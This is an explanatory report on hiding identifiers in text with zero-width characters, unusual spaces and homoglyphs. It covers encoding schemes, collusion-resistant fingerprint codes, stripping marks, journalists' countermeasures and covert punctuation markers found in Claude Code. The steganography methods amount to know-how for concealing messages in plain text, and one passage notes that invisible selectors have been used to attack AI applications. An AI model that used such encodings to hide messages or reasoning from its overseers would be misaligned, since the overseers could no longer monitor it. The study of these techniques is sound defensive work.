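# Zero-width character fingerprints in text: tracing leaks and marking AI output

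## Invisible characters and what they are used for

A zero-width character fingerprint is a hidden identifier made of characters that a computer stores in the text but that take up no space on the screen. A sender who puts a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy of a document can later check a leaked copy to work out whose it was. Some people have proposed marking AI-written text in the same way, so that a teacher or publisher could tell where a passage came from.

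### Text as a row of numbers

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all current software follows, gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, with A to F standing for 10 to 15). Capital A is U+0041, and a space is U+0020. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit behind the standard, announced a total of 172,808 characters when it released version 18.0 in September 2026.

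Most Unicode characters have a visible shape, but some only control how software treats the characters around them. The line feed, U+000A, is a familiar example. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the chapter of the standard that covers most of the characters below, gives the sequence 0057, 0058, 000A, 0059, 005A for the letters WX, a line break and the letters YZ. The sequence contains five code points, but a reader sees only four letters.

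Two strings can look identical and still differ. UnicodeFYI's *Zero Width Characters*, a page on a reference site for programmers, demonstrates this with the username "admin". Adding a zero-width space after the "m" leaves the name looking the same on screen, but it now has six code points instead of five, so a program that compares the two finds them unequal. An impostor can exploit this. It can also cause problems by accident, as when a user pastes a password containing a hidden character, later types what looks like the same password, and cannot log in. Even an accented letter can be encoded in two ways. "é" can be a single code point or a plain "e" followed by U+0301, a combining accent.

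Anyone who wants to hide a mark in text can use these differences. The usual materials are as follows.

| Character | Code point | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Allows a line break where no space shows |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | Keeps two letters from connecting |
| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | Connects letters, or combines emoji |
| Word joiner | U+2060 | Forbids a line break |
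| Three-per-em space | U+2004 | A space one third of an em wide (an em is the height of the type) |
| Narrow no-break space | U+202F | A thin space at which a line may not break |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Choose a visual form of the character before them |
| Homoglyphs | e.g. Cyrillic а, U+0430, for Latin a, U+0061 | Ordinary letters of another script or notation |

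"Character mark" is a convenient name for a hidden mark made from any of these, because "zero-width" fits only some of them. An unusual space is visible as a gap of slightly odd width, and a homoglyph is a visible letter used in place of the correct one. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier, 2025) tested ten published methods. Three hide their message in zero-width characters, four use only spaces, tabs or line breaks, and three use homoglyphs, two of them together with unusual spaces.

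### What the characters are for

Unicode added all of these characters for purposes other than hiding information. Thai is written without spaces between words, so software can't use spaces to decide where to break a line. A zero-width space marks a word boundary where a break is allowed. The Unicode Consortium gives the same use for Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese, and warns that the character may appear as a small gap when a program stretches a line to fill the column. The word joiner prevents a line break. Placed after the "e" in "base+delta", it keeps the plus sign from moving to the next line.

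Until Unicode 3.2, the character U+FEFF did the job that the word joiner does now. Today it is mainly used at the start of a file as a "byte order mark", which indicates the order in which a program should read the bytes. If someone joins two files without removing the second file's mark, the mark ends up in the middle of the text. A crude search for hidden characters will find it even though nobody hid it there.

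The zero-width non-joiner is needed for correct spelling in Persian. Persian uses the Arabic script, in which neighbouring letters connect as in handwriting, but the plural ending *-hā* often has to stand unconnected from its noun while remaining part of the same word. To write *ketāb-hā* ("books") correctly, a writer types a non-joiner between the noun and the ending. Without it, the letters run together. The Iranian national standard calls the character a "pseudo space".

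The zero-width joiner, the non-joiner's counterpart, signals that the characters on either side of it should connect. In several Indian scripts it selects a shortened "half-form" of a consonant. Most people outside India and Iran encounter it in emoji. The family of four that appears as a single picture is a man, a woman, a girl and a boy with a joiner between each adjacent pair, making seven code points. According to UnicodeFYI, a filter that deletes every invisible formatting character can split the family into separate emoji.

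A variation selector follows a character and specifies a particular form of it, such as a not-equals sign with a vertical slash, or a warning sign as a coloured emoji instead of plain type. There are 256 selectors, the same as the number of values a byte can take. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences*, only combinations on its official lists are valid, and users may not define their own. If someone uses an unlisted combination, the standard fallback is to display the base character as usual and keep the selector invisible. This is meant to let old software handle new text, but it also lets someone attach a selector to any letter without most readers noticing.

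In March 2026 Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, objected that outside specifications were planning to use the selectors to hide metadata in plain text. The three, who help maintain the Unicode standard, proposed that software display a misplaced selector as a missing-character symbol. Version 18.0 of the standard, released in September, clarified which uses conform and recommended making the others visible. The announcement cited security, since researchers have shown that runs of invisible selectors can be used to attack AI applications. The recommendation matters for everything built on such characters, because they are invisible only by a convention that software follows, and the body that wrote the convention now wants exceptions to it.

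Many homoglyphs exist because Unicode encodes scripts separately. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are different characters even where a font draws them alike, and UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* uses this pair to illustrate the impersonation of usernames and web addresses. Other homoglyphs come from specialized notations. Phoneticians need a "g" that always has an open tail, so that shape has its own code point, U+0261, and in many fonts it looks the same as the everyday letter. The Unicode Consortium keeps a data file of such look-alikes, which it calls confusables, but the file is incomplete, so a program that relies on it will miss some substitutions. For version 18.0, the editors added parts of a large backlog of public suggestions, according to the Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*.

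Ordinary software is generally designed to ignore zero-width characters. The Unicode Consortium advises that spell-checkers and search functions should normally skip the joiners when matching text, except in scripts where they affect meaning. A word processor that follows this advice will find a marked word in a search and won't underline it as misspelled, which helps whoever hid the mark. Because invisible characters also have legitimate uses, their presence shows very little about whether anyone put a mark there.

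### Which copy, which source, what history

A hidden mark can answer several different questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from using one word for all of them.

A fingerprint is a mark that identifies a particular copy of a text, so it has to differ from copy to copy, and the sender has to keep a list of who received which. The information a mark carries is its payload, measured in bits, and a fingerprint needs enough bits to tell all the recipients apart. Sixteen bits give 65,536 combinations, which UnicodeFYI notes would cover every employee of a large organisation. A fingerprint identifies the leaked copy but not necessarily the person who leaked it, since the recipient may have forwarded the file or lost a laptop.

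Answering "Which source made this?" takes much less information. A watermark, in the sense used here, is usually the same in everything its source produces, and at minimum it only has to be present or absent. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*, call that a zero-bit watermark, and a mark with a longer message a multi-bit one. They use "watermark" more broadly than this report does and would count a fingerprint as one too. Hellmeier goes further and uses the word for all ten of the tested methods, including some that their inventors meant for secret messages, arguing that the boundary with steganography (hidden communication) is fluid. Keeping the purposes separate helps a reader judge what a given mark can prove.

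A signed credential is a provenance record that openly lists who made a text, with which tool, and what was changed afterwards. The best-known kind is the manifest defined by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that writes standards for such records. The issuer signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from the holder of the private key and has not been altered since. A valid signature does not prove that the record is true, because an issuer can sign a mistake or a lie.

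A mark's purpose is independent of the characters used to make it. The same invisible characters could encode an employee's number, the name of an AI system, or an entire signed record hidden in a plain paragraph.

### Marks in the characters and marks in the choices

Text from an AI system can also be marked through the choice of words, rather than the characters that spell them. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. After "The meeting starts at", for example, "nine" might have a probability of 0.3, "ten" 0.25 and "noon" 0.1, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The chosen token is added to the text before the next step. Often several tokens would do equally well, so whoever runs the model can let a secret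 key influence the picks. Over enough text, this leaves a pattern, called a statistical watermark, that someone with the key can test for.

Character marks work on more texts than statistical watermarks do, because they can be added to any finished text, whoever wrote it. They also leave the wording unchanged. Hellmeier left out methods that alter the wording because nobody wants a marking tool to rephrase a contract or a poem. Liu and colleagues describe such methods for finished text. Some swap words for synonyms, and others rearrange the grammar, for example by making an active sentence passive to record one value and leaving another construction unchanged to record a different one. A statistical watermark doesn't alter an existing text, because the model produces the marked text as its first version. But it works by influencing the model's token choices, so it requires control of the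 model during writing and can't mark a memo that a person typed.

Against that, someone who retypes a paragraph from the screen reproduces every word and none of the hidden characters.

### How to judge a mark

The first test of a detector is whether it finds a mark that is there. Liu and colleagues describe a detector as a function D that takes a text t and returns a message w, or nothing if it finds no mark. A model can detect a mark without being able to read it. Hellmeier gave six language models ten marked versions of a dummy text and one unmarked version, and asked whether each contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all eleven right. But when Hellmeier told the models which method had marked each text and asked for the hidden message, none of the six returned the exact phrase. The models were from 2025, and Hellmeier expected later ones to succeed.

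A false positive is a detector's report of a mark in text that did not come from the marked source. Hellmeier's experiment included only one unmarked text, which is too few to measure the false positive rate reliably. The rate matters most where honest texts vastly outnumber marked ones. If a detector wrongly flags one honest essay in a hundred and a university runs ten thousand honest essays through it, about a hundred students face an accusation. A detector of character marks can easily make this error by treating any invisible character as a mark, which would flag a correctly spelled Persian essay.

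Then there is survival under copying and editing, which researchers call robustness. Liu and colleagues write the requirement as

P(D(U(t)) = w) > β

where t is a text that carries the message w, U is whatever someone does to the text, and β is the lowest success rate that the user will accept. Everything hangs on U. Pasting a paragraph into an email is one U, deleting half the sentences is another and paraphrasing the whole is a third, and a mark can come through one of them intact and vanish under the next. A claim that a mark is "robust" means little until its author names the change.

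Stripping removes a mark without changing the readable text. For character marks, the survey by Liu and colleagues points to canonicalization, which replaces each unusual code point with its standard equivalent. A paraphrase may destroy a mark just as thoroughly, but it counts as editing because the person removing the mark has to give up some of the original wording.

Forgery, or spoofing, means placing a source's mark on text that the source did not produce. Liu and colleagues warn that easily noticed marks are vulnerable to forgery as well as removal, since a person who can see where the hidden characters sit may be able to copy them into a different text. A detector working as designed would then report a false positive.

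## How an identifier is hidden in text and read back

Suppose an organisation numbers the 4,096 recipients of a confidential memo from 0 to 4,095. A program writes each person's number into their copy in invisible characters, and if a copy leaks, the organisation extracts the number and looks it up.

### Encoding and decoding a number

The program first writes the number in binary. Twelve bits have 4,096 possible values, so twelve are enough here. In general, N recipients need log₂ N bits, rounded up. Recipient 2,741 becomes 101010110101, which is 2,048 + 512 + 128 + 32 + 16 + 4 + 1.

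Next the program needs an alphabet, a fixed set of invisible characters that stand for bits. The simplest alphabet has two characters, such as the zero-width space for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1. Recipient 2,741's mark is then a string of twelve characters. Each takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode text, so the file grows by 36 bytes.

A larger alphabet makes the mark shorter. With four characters, each can stand for two bits. For example, the zero-width space can mean 00, the non-joiner 01, the joiner 10 and the word joiner 11. The program then splits the number into 10 10 10 11 01 01 and inserts three joiners, a word joiner and two non-joiners, for a total of six characters, or 18 bytes.

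To read the mark, a decoder goes through the leaked copy one code point at a time, skips everything outside its alphabet, and turns the rest back into bits. It needs a record of which character stands for which value, but not the original memo. If someone swaps the two values in the two-character version, the same twelve characters give 010101001010, which is recipient 1,354.

None of this is hard to program. In *Unicode Steganography*, Thompson (2021) describes returning to old code from a job that involved tracking users who copied text from one site to others. Thompson also published a Python package that adds a mark with a single function call. McLoone's *TextWatermark* is a similar tool for the Wolfram programming language. Its default method uses one invisible character instead of two, and either adds a zero-width space after an ordinary space or leaves it out. If a zero-width space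 means 1 and its absence means 0, recipient 2,741 needs only seven insertions. But a copy that has lost all its marks then reads as all zeros, so the sender should not assign the number 0 to anyone.

The position of a character can carry information too. Ishtiaq, Ejaz and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Imperceptibility*, divide a text into equal partitions and insert one of eight zero-width characters in each. A partition with m possible positions carries log₂ m + log₂ 8 bits. In a memo of 1,000 characters, a single insertion is enough to encode recipient number 2,741. The first three bits of that number, 101, equal 5 and select the character, and the other nine, 010110101, equal 181 and select the position. Fewer insertions keep the text closer to the original, which was the aim, but the mark becomes fragile. If an editor adds a five-letter word and a space near the top of the memo, the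 character moves to position 187, and the mark decodes to recipient 2,747.

### Spaces and homoglyphs

A character count can reveal inserted characters. Other methods avoid this by replacing existing characters. Rizzo, Bertini and Montesi (2019), in *Fine-grain watermarking for intellectual property protection*, use sixteen letters and punctuation marks that each have one look-alike. The usual character means 0 and the look-alike means 1. Most of the look-alikes are Roman numerals, which Unicode encodes separately from letters, so the lowercase Roman numeral for 100 can replace a "c".

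They also use eight kinds of space, each encoding three bits. The four spaces in a five-word phrase could alone encode recipient number 2,741. In binary, this number is 101 010 110 101, which their table represents as a thin space, a three-per-em space, a narrow no-break space and another thin space.

Replacing characters can change how the text looks. Rizzo and colleagues compared their letter pairs in ten fonts and found the letters in each pair indistinguishable, but the unusual spaces have slightly different widths and shift the words along the line. McLoone warns that homoglyphs may be visible in some fonts, though not in Arial. Homoglyphs can also interfere with searching, since a search for "civil" may miss the word if one of its letters is really a numeral.

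The simplest variant needs no unusual characters. A single space between words means 0 and a double space means 1. Encoding recipient number 2,741 in binary takes twelve gaps, seven of them double spaces. An attentive reader can see the double spaces. Rizzo and colleagues laid a marked text over the original and showed that they push the words well out of line.

### A method that uses only spaces

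The method in *Innamark* (2025) replaces every ordinary space in a text with one of five other space characters. Four of them stand for numbers: U+2008, a punctuation space, means 0; U+2009, a thin space, means 1; U+202F, a narrow no-break space, means 2; and U+205F, a medium mathematical space, means 3. The fifth, the three-per-em space (U+2004), marks the start of each copy of the message.

Each byte takes four spaces, because four symbols with four possible values each have 256 combinations. The encoder divides the byte by 4 repeatedly and records the remainders. In the developers' example, the message is "John", and J has the value 74. Dividing 74 by 4 gives 18 with remainder 2, then 4 with remainder 2, then 1 with remainder 0, and finally 0 with remainder 1. The program writes these remainders as two narrow no-break spaces, a punctuation space and a thin space. The decoder recovers 74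 by adding 2 + 2×4 + 0×16 + 1×64.

A one-byte tag between the separator and the message records whether the sender turned on options such as compression or encryption. With the separator and tag included, "John" takes 21 spaces, and the number 2,741, stored as two bytes, would take 13. If the text has more spaces than the message needs, the program starts again with another separator and continues until no ordinary space remains. If the text has fewer, the message doesn't fit.

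Replacing spaces keeps the number of characters the same, but the file grows because each new space takes three bytes in UTF-8 instead of one. Replacement also avoids a small giveaway, since inserted characters can make the cursor seem to stick for one press of an arrow key.

The developers compared the method with nine others on a million randomly chosen English Wikipedia articles, averaging 2,514 characters each. To measure capacity, they hid one byte in an article and lengthened the message until it no longer fitted. They could do this for only six of the ten methods, because the other four insert characters and have no fixed limit. On average, *Innamark* held 93 bytes. A method by Shiu and colleagues held the least, at 26 bytes, and UniSpaCh, which also fills the gaps between paragraphs, held the most, at 1,983.

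The paper reports 93/2,514 as 0.04 bits per character, but the unit appears to be wrong. The procedure counts bytes, and the same benchmark gives roughly 0.1 or less for the homoglyph method of Rizzo and colleagues, who had measured 0.632 bits. Counting bytes instead of bits lowers the figure by a factor of eight, which explains most of that gap. *Innamark* can therefore hide 744 bits in an average article, or just under 300 bits per 1,000 characters.

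To test invisibility and robustness, the developers ran every method twice, once with a four-character message and once with a 455-character one. They measured invisibility by a standard string-similarity score, the number of characters, the file size and the movement of the cursor. The long message is a severe test for a method with limited capacity. *Innamark* needs 1,825 spaces to hide it, nearly five times as many as the average article seems to have.

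### Capacity per 1,000 characters

In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated the most hidden data that text could hold in 40 language varieties. A character with k interchangeable forms, itself included, can carry log₂ k bits. They averaged this across characters, weighted by how often each appears in real text. For English, replacing characters gives 4.78 bits per character, and putting at most one of four zero-width characters in each gap between characters adds 2.30.

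| Method | Bits per 1,000 English characters |
|---|---|
| One or two spaces between words | about 150 |
| *Innamark*, corrected to bits | about 300 |
| Homoglyphs and spaces, Rizzo and colleagues | about 630 |
| One of four zero-width characters, or none, in each gap | about 2,300 |
| Every replacement and insertion, Nemecek and colleagues | about 7,090 |

The last row is an upper limit that no careful sender would approach, because it includes wide and mathematical letters that a reader would notice. When Nemecek and colleagues kept only the substitutes that Unicode allows in identifiers such as usernames, English replacement capacity fell from 4.78 bits to 1.42.

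Other scripts can hold much less hidden data. Khmer can hold at most 2.14 bits per character, mainly because Unicode contains few look-alikes for its letters. The two joiners also can't serve as marking characters in Persian, Arabic and many Indian scripts, because they affect how words are written.

A 12-bit number fits easily in any of these schemes. Capacity starts to matter when the sender wants the mark to survive in an excerpt or resist tampering.

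### Excerpts and repetition

A leaker may publish only one paragraph. If the mark sits in one block, as in the tool StegCloak, the excerpt contains either all of it or none. Spreading the twelve bits over twelve gaps between words means an excerpt can contain some of them. An excerpt with eight of the bits leaves four unknown, which narrows 4,096 recipients to 16, provided the investigator can match the excerpt with the original and see which bits are missing.

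Repeating the number is better still. Text has about 150 spaces per 1,000 characters, so a sender who hides one bit per space can write a 12-bit number twelve times in that length. But decoding then requires finding where a copy of the number begins. If an excerpt starts one bit late, the next twelve bits are 010101101011, which decode to 1,387, the number of a recipient who had nothing to do with the leak.

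A separator solves this. In the 13-space version of the example, any excerpt with 25 consecutive marked spaces must contain a separator followed by a complete copy. An investigator who has the original can instead line up the excerpt with it. Rizzo and colleagues use no separator. They take 64 bits from the excerpt and rotate them one step at a time until the result matches a value they can calculate independently.

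Their experiment shows how much repetition helps. They marked 1,000 *New York Times* articles with a 64-bit code, which needs 101 characters on average, and then tried to recover it from every run of 32 consecutive words. They succeeded with 99.92% of the runs. Five other methods succeeded with between 0 and 1.9%. One of the methods that recovered none was their own earlier one, which has the same capacity but no repetition.

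Repeating the code also helped it survive editing. After the researchers deleted a random tenth of the words, they could still read the code in 98.2% of articles. Each copy spans about 16 words and has roughly a one-in-five chance of escaping untouched, but an average article contains about forty copies, so at least one is likely to survive.

Using more marks makes them easier to find. By default, McLoone's tool puts 26 invisible spaces in the first 300 characters of *Alice in Wonderland*. A "sparsity" setting spreads them out, but recovering the message then requires a longer excerpt.

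### Damaged marks

If the sender has assigned all 4,096 numbers, a damaged number will identify the wrong recipient. For example, changing the last bit of 2,741 gives 2,740, which belongs to someone else. A checksum can detect this damage. The program calculates extra bits from the number and stores them beside it, and the decoder repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the decoder can reject that copy of the number and try the next. *Innamark* offers a 32-bit checksum called CRC32 and lists it under error correction, but a checksum alone only detects errors.

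An error-correcting code also recovers the original bits. The crudest kind stores three copies and takes the majority value for each bit. A Hamming code, a classic design from 1950, needs far fewer extra bits. Adding five check bits to the original twelve lets the decoder locate any single wrong bit and flip it.

Inserted characters are more likely to disappear than to turn into one another. If the third character of a repeated mark for recipient 2,741 disappears, all later bits move up one place, and the decoder reads 100101101011, which is recipient 2,411. A Hamming code can't repair this, because it works only if the bits are still in their places.

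With replaced spaces, the decoder can detect lost values. If software turns an unusual space back into an ordinary one, the gap between the words remains and shows where a value is missing. A known loss is easier to repair than an undetected error because, with three copies, the decoder can recover a value missing from two of them, while a vote can correct an error in only one. The published decoder for *Innamark* skips ordinary spaces, though, so it doesn't use this information.

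### Plain numbers, hashes and keyed codes

A recipient who understands the alphabet could decode a plain number and replace it with another to frame someone else. To prevent this, Thompson recommends storing a hash of the number, a fixed-length value computed with a public function that is impractical to reverse.

The protection is weak here because Thompson's example allows for only 65,536 user numbers. A recipient can hash them all in a moment on an ordinary computer, then use the resulting table of hashes and user numbers to pick a victim.

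Rizzo and colleagues use the SipHash function to calculate a 64-bit keyed authentication code from the whole text and the author's password. Anyone can extract the code, but nobody can work out the right code for a different text without the password.

They aimed to prove authorship, so every copy carries the same code. A sender who wanted a fingerprint could add the recipient's number to the calculation. To trace a leak, the sender would calculate the codes for all 4,096 recipients and look for a match. A random 64-bit string would match one of them about once in 4.5 quadrillion tries. The method takes 64 bits instead of 12, and the sender needs the complete original to check even a short excerpt. It also can't prevent forgery by someone who copies another recipient's entire mark.

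### When recipients compare copies

Recipients can also work together. Suppose recipient 2,741 compares files with recipient 2,745:

| Recipient | Mark |
|---|---|
| 2,741 | 101010110101 |
| 2,745 | 101010111001 |

The files differ only at the ninth and tenth bits. The two recipients can therefore see part of the mark without knowing how it works, and can choose either version at each of those places. Choosing 0 both times gives 101010110001, which points to recipient 2,737, while choosing 1 both times points to recipient 2,749. Two random 12-bit numbers differ in six places on average. Six differences allow 64 possible mixtures, 62 of which point to an innocent person.

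Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied how to assign marks so that such a mixture can still be traced to someone who took part. Work of this kind relies on the marking assumption, which Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) describe in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*. It holds that colluders can detect and edit a position only if their copies differ there. Where all their copies have the same symbol, the forged copy must have it too.

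Suppose two colluders have random 64-bit codes that agree in 32 places. Any mixture of the two matches at least one of them in 48 or more places, while an unrelated code matches it in about 32. The sender can therefore look for the closest code, but 64 bits are too few to identify a colluder reliably. Among the other 4,094 recipients, there is about a 15% chance that at least one has a code that also matches in at least 48 places.

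*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) describes a more efficient design. For each position, the sender secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability. When the sender finds a forged copy, they score every recipient at every position, giving the most weight to rare matches. In the version that Laarhoven and de Weger analyse, if p is 0.1 and the forged copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains 3 points and anyone else loses a third of a point. Innocent recipients average zero while colluders accumulate points, so the sender accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

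The length of the original Tardos code is

ℓ = 100 c² ln(n/ε)

where n is the number of recipients, c is the largest number of colluders that the code must withstand, and ε is the accepted probability of accusing anyone innocent. The codes of Boneh and Shaw were about the square of this length. Laarhoven and de Weger proved that 23.79 can replace the 100, and that for very large groups of colluders about 4.93 is enough.

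For the memo, with two colluders and a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false accusation, the original formula gives a code length of about 6,090 bits and the improved one gives 1,449. At the capacity that Rizzo and colleagues measured, 1,449 bits need around 2,300 characters, or a page of text. The code length grows with the square of the number of colluders, so protection against ten takes 25 times as many bits as protection against two, which is more than most memos can hold.

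All of this depends on the marking assumption, which character marks don't satisfy. A film can be marked with tiny changes to the picture that a pirate with only one copy can't easily locate. But someone who knows the alphabet can find every zero-width character in a single copy of a text, including those that all the colluders share. Thompson gives a few lines of code that look for suspicious characters, and another few that delete everything except basic letters, digits and punctuation. The second program removes inserted characters even if its user doesn't know the alphabet. Canonicalization does the same for marks made with unusual spaces and homoglyphs.

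Some collusion-resistant codes tolerate missing bits. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), the Tardos code doesn't withstand deliberate erasure, but a later code by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery does, up to a chosen fraction δ of the bits. Its length is proportional to 1/(1 − δ), with very large constants. Tolerating the loss of half the bits doubles the length, and tolerating the loss of 99% multiplies it by a hundred. No code of any length works if the recipient deletes every mark, since δ is then 1.

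## Tracing leaked documents and unauthorised use

The canary trap is an old way to find a leaker, and it doesn't require software. The sender gives each recipient a slightly different copy of a document, records who received which one, and checks which version leaks. As Bell explains in *Digital Whistleblowing in Restricted Environments*, the sender can swap a synonym, reorder a phrase, change a font or slightly alter some numbers in a spreadsheet. In Bell's example, one copy mentions "the newest book for old and young" and another has "latest" instead of "newest". A change of wording survives even when a newspaper prints the sentence, but someone has to write all the variants, and an alert recipient may notice the odd word.

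A program can use zero-width characters to make thousands of distinct copies of a document that all have the same wording. Hackaday's *Hide Secret Messages In Plain Sight With Zero-Width Characters* suggests giving each member of a team a different copy to find out who is leaking.

### How the method became widely known

Zach Aysan, a data scientist and security consultant, worked out the method in early 2016 but didn't publish it until December 2017. His *Zero-Width Characters* (2017) demonstrates it with two sentences that look the same but have hidden characters in different places. Inserting or omitting one kind of character in each of the sentence's ten gaps would allow 1,024 distinct copies. Unlike marks made with fonts or layout, these characters stay in the text when someone removes the formatting, and they are often invisible even in a programmer's terminal.

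Aysan also considered homoglyphs but thought they would be too easy to notice, since fonts render them differently. Variations that occur in ordinary writing seemed safer, such as straight or curly quotation marks, "color" or "colour", and one or two spaces after a sentence.

Aysan first shared the method with friends who were hunting a cyber criminal and suspected an insider, then put off publishing it when the White House began leaking heavily. By late 2017 other people had found the same techniques, and Aysan decided that journalists needed a warning.

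Weeks later, Tom Ross, a developer at the broadcaster Sky, released a working tool that hides a username in text and reads it back. Ross opens his blog post, as quoted in *Read Be careful what you copy*, with a sentence containing ten zero-width spaces and asks readers whether they can tell. Vice's *This Tool Can Help Identify Leakers Who Copy and Paste Secret Info* tested such text in several programs. A website for comparing files displayed the characters as red dots, while Apple's TextEdit showed nothing unusual. Some spellcheckers flagged words with a hidden character in the middle, but not at the beginning or end. The reporter also put a few hidden characters in the article, and Vice's publishing system showed them only in its HTML view.

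### Documented uses and rumours

Ross built the method to trace announcements that a competitive video-game team posted on a private site, in case they appeared elsewhere. Vice doesn't mention anyone being caught. Aysan's friends did find the culprit, who turned out to be an outside hacker rather than an insider.

Other accounts are less well supported. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, recalled without citing a source that player groups in the game *EVE Online* had put patterned zero-width spaces and look-alike letters into forum posts to detect leaks. Tesla reportedly traced a leak by varying the number of ordinary spaces between sentences in staff emails. Even if that story is accurate, it is an example of the canary trap, not of zero-width fingerprinting.

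The small number of confirmed cases is a poor guide to how common the practice is, because an employer who has caught someone this way has a good reason not to explain how.

### The markers in Claude Code

The most thoroughly documented case involves Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and edits code on a user's computer. With each request, the program sends the Claude model a system prompt, which contains instructions and background information, including the sentence "Today's date is 2026-06-30." In mid-2026, developers discovered that the program sometimes changed the punctuation in this sentence to pass information to Anthropic.

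Thereallo published the relevant code from version 2.1.196 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. The code ran only if the user had set a custom address for requests, as people do when they connect through a gateway, a server that forwards traffic to Claude. It compared the gateway's hostname with a list of domains of Chinese companies, AI firms and resellers of Claude access, and with a list of eleven keywords associated with Chinese AI laboratories, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". The result determined which of four similar characters served as the apostrophe in "Today's".

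| Gateway's hostname | Character in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| Matches neither list | Apostrophe, U+0027 |
| Matches a listed domain | Right single quotation mark, U+2019 |
| Contains a laboratory keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe, U+02BC |
| Matches both | Modifier letter prime, U+02B9 |

If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the program also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. The four possible apostrophes carried two bits and the two possible separators carried one, so the sentence carried three bits. A computer set to Shanghai time and connecting through api.moonshot.ai would have sent the prime and the slashes. If the same computer had connected directly to Anthropic, the program would have skipped the check and sent the ordinary sentence. Ordinary punctuation could therefore mean either a direct connection or a computer in another time zone using a gateway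 that matched neither list.

These markers were homoglyphs and ordinary punctuation, not zero-width characters. Everyone in the same category sent the same marks, so the markers were not fingerprints in the strict sense.

Thereallo found the code by inspecting the program, not by intercepting a marked request. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with exposing it first. According to that user, the check had been present since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, and the release notes never mentioned it. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, put the domain list at 147 entries. One was "cn", which matched every address ending in .cn. The program stored both lists lightly scrambled, so a simple text search would not find them.

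Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed on X that the markers were real and called them an experiment, launched in March, to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. It is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build a rival this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, cites a *Washington Post* finding that resellers were offering subscriptions costing $100 a month for as little as $12.

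This purpose explains why a request addressed to a DeepSeek server would carry a marker, which puzzled some readers. Such a request wouldn't normally reach Anthropic, but if the server forwards it to Claude and saves the answer as training data, Anthropic receives the marker with the request.

It is less clear what Anthropic did with the markers. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, by the security company Penligent, notes that the published code shows what the program sent, but not whether Anthropic's servers read all three bits, how long they kept them, or whether anyone lost an account as a result. Penligent also rejects the popular label "backdoor", because the marker code did not copy files, steal passwords or let anyone take control of the computer.

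Shihipar said that Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections, had long meant to remove the markers, and would do so in the next day's release. The markers were gone by early July. Tu (2026) observed in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应* that Anthropic hadn't disputed the technical findings or explained why it had kept the check secret. Alibaba, which Anthropic had also accused of distillation, banned its staff from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks".

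Most of the criticism was about the secrecy. Thereallo thought the aim was reasonable and the feature wasn't malicious, but argued that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field. A coding agent can read files and run commands, so users have to trust the company that makes it, and a hidden signal makes that company's other privacy promises harder to believe. Penligent adds that Anthropic documents the custom address setting for businesses that want to control costs or monitor traffic. Thereallo also thought the check would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual setups, since a serious adversary could defeat it by changing the hostname or time zone.

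Some commenters on Hacker News defended the secrecy because a dishonest gateway could delete or falsify an openly labelled field, whereas a hidden one works until somebody finds it. One added that although any single trick is easy to defeat, a reseller has to find every new trick in every update. This is a fair response to the charge that the markers were useless, but not to the complaint about trust, because the markers could work only as long as users didn't know what their own computers were sending. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that newer methods have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

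### Countermeasures for journalists

Aysan's article lists five precautions for journalists who handle leaked documents. The first and most effective is not to release raw documents or excerpts. A journalist who paraphrases a memo passes on none of its hidden characters and little of its phrasing, but readers can't examine the evidence for themselves. Even a paraphrase can expose the source if the sender varied a fact between copies, such as a figure in a spreadsheet, and the journalist repeats it.

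A journalist can also get the same document from several leakers and check that the copies match byte for byte. This can reveal any kind of mark, including changes of wording, even if the journalist doesn't know what to look for. But it requires a second source who is willing to take the same risk, and many stories have only one source. Matching copies can also still be marked. If the sender gave each department its own version, two colleagues' copies would be identical and would still point to their department.

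Retyping removes every invisible character and homoglyph, but it takes time, and a long document gives the typist many chances to make errors. It preserves anything the typist copies faithfully, including British spellings, double spaces and unusual synonyms. Marks in the wording therefore survive retyping, as d'Amore and Serpi (2021) point out in *Traitor-Proof PDF Watermarking*. They also survive printing and text recognition from a scanned image.

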